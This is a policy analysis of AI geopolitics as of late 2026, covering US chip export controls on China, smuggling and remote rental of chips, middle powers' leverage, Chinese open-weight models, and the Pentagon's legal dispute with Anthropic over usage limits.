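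American policy has alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's TPP and has more memory. On the same day, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against alleged smugglers of Nvidia chips.

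Since January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has decided case by case whether to license sales of H200 chips to China and Macau. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and applicants must list any remote users in China. They must also show that they will export no more than half as much computing power as they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

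### Smuggling, renting and subsidiaries

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

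Those 56 chips would be a tiny part of the total that Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They say restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is equivalent to around a million H100s, or 6% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true equivalent could be higher.

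Their public evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Many of these servers are ordinary and legal to sell to China. But those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too high for ordinary servers. The records are good evidence of a large illegal trade but cannot confirm the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which depends partly on private sources.

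Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the restricted chips that they could not buy without a licence. A company could pay a data centre in Malaysia to train a model on thousands of them, and only the data and the finished model had to cross the border. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Chinese companies can also buy through foreign subsidiaries. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell restricted chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May, evidently because some exporters had overlooked it or hoped to avoid it. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, has been on the US trade blacklist since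 2023, but its American subsidiary Aivres has not. ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using servers from Aivres, according to a newspaper investigation that Asia Times summarises. Nvidia says it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once part of a Chinese gaming business with state ties, quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 processors, between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs records cited in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Its known data centres seemed too small to hold all the processors. Megaspeed legally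 rented capacity to Alibaba, but investigators suspect that the missing chips went to China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the American inquiry, which began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June they inspected a site with Singaporean officials and interviewed the company's chief executive. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

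The US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in the region on 23 November 2026. Four other departments had wanted it to act for months, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). It acted only after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, briefly lost his job in a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American companies now need a licence to sell Megaspeed anything, including spare parts, and the government usually refuses one. The official notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that diversion happened. The Justice Department has a separate criminal inquiry.

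More than a year and a half passed between the first suspicions and the blacklisting, and by then Megaspeed had received no chips from Nvidia for 17 months. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a Chinese company could have trained several generations of models on diverted chips before the government responded. Blacklisting also applies to named companies, so the people behind one can register another. Prosecutors bring criminal cases too, and in March 2026 they accused three people of conspiring to smuggle chips. Fortune (2026) describes a growing number of such cases.

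### The rule of 19 November 2026

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly targets the renting of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will consider each application individually.

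The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by dividing a training run between linked sites. The rule also applies to data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving their chips. Those that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting chips for them.

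The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than a Malaysian one can, which shifts the regional market towards firms that Washington can supervise.

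The rule also requires a factory that makes an advanced chip for another company to presume that the chip is restricted, and it gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to prove otherwise. This makes it harder to design chips abroad for China and have TSMC manufacture them. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their own access to chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the bureau that issued it.

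Companies reacted before any deadline passed. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to train models at home and keep using foreign data centres to run them. That could work, because running a model can be divided among small, unconnected sites much more easily than training one.

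### What another four years might do

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how two American policies would affect the gap between all the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies, and the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then shrinks. Under strict enforcement, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China, which doubles the gap from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1 in 2027. After that, the gap depends mainly on how many chips China can make.

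A gap in compute can also be expressed as a delay, meaning the time since the United States had as much compute as China has now:

delay in months = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world total has since 2022, Rhodium's figures correspond to these delays:

| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, fast growth in Chinese chip production |
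|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 (20 months) | 5 to 1 (16 months) | 3 to 1 (11 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 (25 months) | 17 to 1 (28 months) | 5 to 1 (16 months) |

Measured this way, strict enforcement adds about five months in 2027 and between five and twelve in 2030. Chinese compute would still grow. If American compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year while the gap widened from 12-fold to 17-fold, Chinese companies would have about 25 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2027.

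Whether a few extra months matter depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that AI may soon be able to develop its own successors, and that whoever does so first could gain a lasting lead. They want to use the American advantage while it is largest. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing down for safety only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang expects self-improvement to be a more ordinary step in AI progress. He argues that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones.

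For Huang to be right about 2030, denying China chips would have to make Chinese production grow quickly, and renting them out would have to keep that growth slow. The table shows a gap of 5 to 1 both under strict enforcement with fast growth and under the transactional policy with slow growth, so the United States would have given up the rental revenue for nothing. But if Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap whether that growth is fast or slow. Equal growth seems more realistic, because Rhodium describes a Chinese government that is already trying to do without American chips and expects it to keep trying. Production also depends heavily on equipment and memory, which the United States could keep restricting even while it rents out chips.

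The history of nuclear reactors gives Huang some support. Britain and France developed their own designs when they could not get American enriched fuel, and cheap fuel later helped persuade Europe to adopt American reactors. But China has much more reason than those American allies had to fear that its supplier would cut it off.

Rhodium thinks neither policy is likely in its pure form. The US government may waver between them, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the people with influence in the White House keep changing. In that case, the controls could push China towards its own chips without slowing it much in the meantime.

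### Slower AI or different AI?

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that a shortage of chips slows them down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Z.ai had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may not do so until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. Its Beijing competitor Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, but that gap could grow to a year or more if the company loses all access to rented Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Both delays are forecasts, and a company that wants the chip restrictions relaxed or needs an excuse for a late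 product has reason to exaggerate.

So far, however, four years of controls have not obviously lengthened Chinese models' average seven-month lag behind American ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so the model's success is better evidence of a gap in the first rules than of a failure of later ones. A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review nevertheless treats the success of V3 and R1 as a sign that the controls had failed. Smuggling and renting chips have also weakened the controls. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, and they might have caught up.

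V3 is also the clearest case of an export control changing how a model was built. The H800 was handicapped by its slow links to other chips, so DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce the resulting delays, even reserving part of each processor to manage the traffic. The Union Navy's blockade similarly changed British spinning machines, though the mills still spun cotton. V3 also remains a transformer, which DeepSeek trained in much the usual way.

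Export controls are only one reason to economise on chips. Chinese companies have less money than their American competitors, and every developer saves money by using fewer chips. The Allen Institute built an efficient model in the United States, where no embargo applied. A general preference for smaller or cheaper models therefore cannot be traced to the American rules, unlike DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips, which solved a problem those rules had created.

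A lasting change is more likely to come through hardware. If Chinese developers train mainly on Huawei's chips, they will choose methods that run well on them, and Huawei will design its next chips for those methods. Nvidia's chips and the transformer shaped each other in a similar way. The result could eventually be a separate Chinese line of AI, or the same designs running on different chips. On present evidence, export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat and changed its engineering, but have not changed the basic kind of system that Chinese companies build.

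The controls have drawbacks whether or not they work. The Cairo Review estimates the disruption to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars and argues that the controls make it harder to agree on AI safety. It also warns that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to build decisive AI with Taiwanese chips. That danger would grow if the controls succeeded, because China would have less to fear from falling behind if it could make its own advanced chips.

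### China's controls on its own technology

China has chokepoints too. By May 2025 it had responded to the American controls by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, which many manufacturers need. On 16 October 2026 it also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the government adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the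 listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

A Chinese company would thus need permission to sell a foreign bank a private copy of a restricted model, but not to run the model for the bank on the company's own computers. The draft therefore favours selling access, which would leave the customer dependent on its Chinese supplier. It may also encourage companies to publish technology, since published technology needs no licence. The November rule in the United States, by contrast, formally abolished a category of controls on model weights, part of the AI Diffusion Rule that the government had never enforced.

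The Chinese proposal is unlikely to hold back American AI, because American companies don't depend on Chinese models and can already study the published ones. It would matter more if Chinese developers took the lead in some field. For now, it gives the Chinese government a say over which companies may take their technology abroad, and something to offer in negotiations with Washington.

### What would settle the dispute by 2030

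Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market predicts weak controls when two great powers are bitter rivals, and so far the controls on chips have leaked badly. But her theory is about great powers trying to keep technology from smaller countries, while the United States is trying to keep it from its rival. The closest nuclear precedent is the American attempt to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which failed in four years. The chip controls also leak for a different reason. Nuclear technology spread because suppliers competed to sell reactors, whereas advanced chips come from very few makers but pass through a great many resellers, server companies and data centres, and a government can supervise TSMC much more easily than a two-year-old cloud company in Singapore.

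The nuclear cartel also sold reactors while refusing to sell the plants that make their fuel. The AI equivalent would be to rent chips to China but deny it chipmaking equipment, which would combine Rhodium's transactional policy with tighter controls further up the supply chain. Strict enforcement withholds the chips as well.

The deadline of 17 February 2027 makes a useful test, because some Chinese developers rely on rented chips much more than others do.

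| What to observe | If controls slow Chinese AI | If controls redirect it | If controls do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag behind American models | It rises above 14 months, the most so far, and stays there | It stays near seven months, although Chinese developers use far less compute | It stays near seven months, with similar methods |
| Developers that relied on renting | They fall behind other Chinese developers after February 2027 | They change their methods or chips first | They keep pace with the others |
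| Chinese chip production | It grows slowly, and the compute gap approaches 17 to 1 | It speeds up after each new restriction | It follows plans that predate the restrictions |
| Design of Chinese models | The same as American designs, but later | Features appear that suit Chinese chips and that American developers do not copy | The same as American designs |

A longer lag would not be enough to identify the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their limits on using their models' output to train other models, and that could make Chinese developers fall behind too. Comparing Chinese companies that rent chips with those that do not would help, since the new limits on output should affect both groups in much the same way.

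These observations would reveal little unless the United States enforced its rules. If restricted chips kept arriving at the rate SemiAnalysis describes, a steady seven-month lag in 2030 would show that the controls were easy to evade, but not what would have happened if they had been enforced.

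## How much influence do other countries have?

American controls on China's AI depend on chip and equipment makers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The European Union (EU) can set rules for a market of about 450 million people, and the Gulf states have energy, land and money for data centres. These countries might be able to change which AI people build and who can use it, or they might only get better terms from whichever superpower they buy from.

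### Chokepoints outside the superpowers

The Netherlands may have held back Chinese AI more than any country except the United States. Since 2019 it has not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and without them Chinese factories struggle to make competitive AI chips. But the Dutch government did this under American pressure, and it has less freedom to allow sales that the United States opposes. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict much of what ASML still sells in China. On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

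Dutch decisions about chipmaking equipment could matter as much to China as the American rules on chips, because China needs foreign equipment to make more chips of its own. The decisions would mainly affect how much compute Chinese developers have, and only indirectly what they build with it.

South Korea's position is nearly as strong. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix earned 50% of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the two Korean companies' combined share has stayed at around 80%. Sanjeev Rana, an analyst quoted in *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck* (Lee, 2026), calls memory the key bottleneck in the AI supply chain.

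Governments rarely use such positions because customers respond by looking for substitutes. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese companies. The chipmakers found other suppliers, South Korea began making more of the chemicals itself, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

Taiwan could do the most damage, since TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. It mainly uses its position to remain indispensable. Its rules bar TSMC from using its newest production methods abroad for a time. This affects where companies make AI chips but not how people use them.

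### Rules for a large market

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, about $14 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $420 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice on how to comply, but Meta refused.

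The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that has to meet strict rules in one big market often follows them everywhere, because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Safety testing is a likely example in AI, since a developer can test a model once and release it worldwide. However, the leading American developers had published safety policies before the EU's AI Act applied to them, so it is hard to tell how much the law changed their practices.

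Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its image-processing Llama models from users in the EU. The EU would find it much harder to exclude American companies, because its five largest cloud providers are all American. In a report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission expects European businesses and public authorities to go on relying on American AI. The EU can therefore influence how developers test and document their models, but it would struggle to enforce a demand if developers would rather leave the European market than meet it.

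### Data centres in the Gulf

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to license exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the Commerce Department (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. The deal sets security conditions on physical and remote access and requires checks on customers' identities. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI and have made American chips a major subject of their talks with President Trump, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026).

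Hosting data centers gives a government some leverage over the companies that build there, because they cannot move the power stations if they leave. But the chips become obsolete within a few years, and the United States decides whether to license their replacements. A Gulf state that ignored the American conditions could keep its existing chips, but it would gradually fall behind. So far, the Gulf states have had much more influence over where AI runs, and perhaps over how quickly American companies can expand, than over which AI those companies build.

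### American packages and Chinese downloads

The United States and China both want other countries to use their technology. The US government promotes complete systems through the American AI Exports Program, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's name for AI). Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected the first 33 groups, each of which offers a package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications.

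According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will present these packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". Chosen packages get priority referrals for federal financing and faster export reviews, which are valuable only because the government's own export controls slow sales down. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

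Chinese developers that publish their models' weights usually offer no data centre or financing, but users can download the models for free and run them on their own servers. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to use only proprietary ones. According to an article in Just Security, they are therefore likely to adapt open models to their own languages and laws.

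Even American companies that could easily pay for American models use Chinese ones. Two US House committees began investigating this in April 2026, and their Republican chairs published a report on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the trend to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, and neither has paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

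These examples show that large companies find Chinese models good enough for everyday work, but they don't show how many companies use them. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the world's AI runs on Chinese weights, because free downloads don't produce sales figures, and a user can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product.

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They also warn that Chinese developers have started to demand separate agreements from some large commercial users. The comparison is fair in that models can be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that one replacement could take six months. The comparison is weaker on dependence on the supplier, because if Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb could keep running the ones it has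 and would lose only future improvements.

Customers of closed American models are more exposed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They did not return until 1 July, so foreign companies that relied on them had to use something else for nearly three weeks. After that, a government might reasonably prefer a model that no foreign official can switch off, even if it is seven months behind the frontier.

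Freely downloadable model weights therefore undermine American conditions on models much more than American conditions on chips. Qatar can download Qwen without anyone's permission, but the chips needed to run it at scale come with American conditions. Al Majalla reports that Washington and Beijing are making it harder for countries to combine technology from both. Airbnb's use of Chinese models on American servers suggests that combining them is still easy for a company with the expertise.

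### What controls can reach after publication

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The Biden administration exempted published weights from the controls on model weights it wrote in January 2025.

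Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government has the most control before release, while the developer still holds the only copies. After release, it can restrict access to the chips needed to run the model for many users or to train its successor. It can also pressure companies that host the model, exclude the model from public contracts, or impose sanctions on the developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

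Such measures affect large, law-abiding organisations most. Airbnb would presumably stop using Qwen if the law required it, but a criminal running the model on a rented server would not. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Controls could make the next version of the model harder to train or host, but the attacker could keep using the current one.

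Just Security argues that restricting American open models would probably not slow China down and would lead other countries to build on Chinese models instead. That seems right if American and Chinese models are close substitutes, as they are for summarising support calls. The argument is less convincing when only an American model has a dangerous capability, because keeping that model's weights private would deny the capability to everyone else for a while.

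### Europe's seven computing centres

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion was committed at the time, and the chips will be American. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028. The budget looks tight, because it comes to about $49,000 per chip and also has to cover buildings, networks and power equipment.

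The table compares these plans with the compute that the leaders already have. It assumes that each new chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, roughly the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The American and Chinese figures are Stanford HAI's world total multiplied by Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share.

| | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with current US compute |
|---|---|---|---|
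| United States, now | – | 12.3 million | 100% |
| China, now | – | 1.7 million | 14% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, planned | At least 700,000 | 1.75 million | 14% |
| Qatar, including American-run sites | Up to 300,000 | 0.75 million | 6% |
| Qatar's national company alone | Up to 100,000 | 0.25 million | 2% |

The seven gigafactories would give Europe about as much extra compute as China has now, but the leading countries will also keep adding compute. If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year for two more years, it will equal about 134 million H100s, and the gigafactories will have 1.3% as much. Even if Europe waits for chips that are each worth ten H100s, that figure rises only to about 5%.

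Europe would still have plenty of compute to train a capable model, since a single gigafactory would have almost fifty times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. But chips may not be Europe's main problem. The French AI company Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, yet McNeil reports that it has not kept pace with DeepSeek, which has had to work around American export controls. Europe also has to attract researchers, investors and customers who could all go elsewhere.

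Smaller countries often adapt models developed elsewhere. Singapore's national programme, for example, built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. This is a cheap way to serve languages that large companies neglect, and Singapore can keep using the result whatever Alibaba does next. This approach changes who can use AI but leaves the basic design to Alibaba.

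### Could these countries achieve more together?

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, the economist and trade specialist Alex Capri (2026) proposes that middle powers such as European countries, Canada, Australia and Japan create new institutions for AI safety. One possible model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members share funding and equipment. By Capri's figures, the United States and China had more than 70% of global AI investment in 2025, 80% of breakthrough research and 61% of AI talent. The other 39% of the talent is divided among all other countries, so they could do much more by pooling it than by working alone.

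The countries with chokepoints also have an advantage that nuclear suppliers lacked. A buyer that Canada refused could try France, so a nuclear cartel needed almost every supplier to take part. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers supply different parts of the same product, so any one of their governments could interrupt advanced chip production on its own. The governments would need each other mainly to withstand retaliation. An agreement to respond jointly to an attack on any one country's exports might be enough to protect the Netherlands from a law like the MATCH Act.

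But these governments want different things. The Netherlands wants to keep selling machines to China, the Gulf states want more American chips, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan want American protection. Their companies also spend far less on AI than American and Chinese ones. American companies spent an estimated $471 billion between 2013 and 2024 and Chinese companies $119 billion, while Britain came third with $28 billion, according to Al Majalla. Many of the countries in Capri's coalition also run their essential services on American technology.

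France's plan for a common European reactor failed in Euratom because the United States offered subsidised fuel. American export packages with federal financing could weaken a joint European AI programme in the same way, by tempting each member with a better product that is available sooner.

Smaller powers can change outcomes without becoming superpowers. Al Majalla points out that the Cold War remained a contest between two superpowers even though Britain, France, China and others built their own bombs. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, the French and Chinese bombs helped push the superpowers into cooperating. Uranium and public orders also allowed Canada to keep its own reactor design. Europe's public sector could be a steady customer for European AI, but Europe has no substitute for American chips.

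Whether middle powers succeed depends on what they are trying to achieve.

| Aim | What would count as success | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better terms | A country gets chips or models and also sets some of the conditions | Qatar has secured chips, mostly on American conditions |
| Protection against a cut-off | Hospitals and ministries keep working when a foreign supplier withdraws | Feasible for models with published weights, much harder for cloud services and chips |
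| Different products | A developer changes a model worldwide to satisfy another country's rules | Plausible for safety testing under EU law, but hard to prove |
| A different kind of AI | A middle-power project develops a design that the leaders neglect, and others adopt it | No clear example |

Europe could achieve any of these aims without matching American compute. The last aim would change the direction of AI development the most, and it may not require keeping up with the leaders. Researchers could use a public computing centre to test alternatives to large language models at full scale, without pressure to make a quick profit. But the Commission wants to use its gigafactories to train the same kind of frontier models that American companies already build.

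## Who has the upper hand, governments or AI companies?

Governments that want frontier AI are mostly imitating products that private companies designed. By contrast, governments led the early development of nuclear technology. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. The Act also abolished patents on atomic weapons and made information about how to build them secret as soon as anyone produced it. Companies such as General Electric ran government plants under contract, but none could own a power reactor.

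The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. They still had to lease their fuel from the government, because Congress did not allow private ownership of fissile material until 1964. Every company entering the industry therefore had to accept the government's conditions before it could sell anything.

AI companies had hundreds of millions of users before the US government claimed any power to hold back a model. No American law gives the government ownership of model weights or requires a federal licence to train a model. When officials wanted more control in 2026, they had to rely on military purchasing and export laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

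### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms let it use the model for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

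In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

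After the American operation to capture Venezuela's president on 3 January, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that this made officials doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

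On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might force it to provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

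Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws, an older one on military purchasing and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The courts disagreed about whether the government's actions against Anthropic were lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the older law, the federal ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law, two to one. In April the same court had declined to suspend it because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases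 in the middle of a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges disagreed about how much control a developer keeps after delivery. Lin noted that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points seem right. A company that cannot switch off an installed model can still decide what the next version will refuse to do, and a customer that needs the latest version has to accept that. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that the law covered only deceptive interference. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label.

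*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to stop a company that sells catering software to the military from using Claude in its own offices, as Hegseth's order to contractors would have done.

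Neither side got what it wanted. The Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic lost a customer and, by its own account in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), billions of dollars of other business. But the Pentagon had an alternative, because OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. Anthropic's record public offering also went ahead, eight weeks after the appeals court ruled against it. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

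### A voluntary order, then a compulsory letter

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose. The order directs federal agencies, not companies, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

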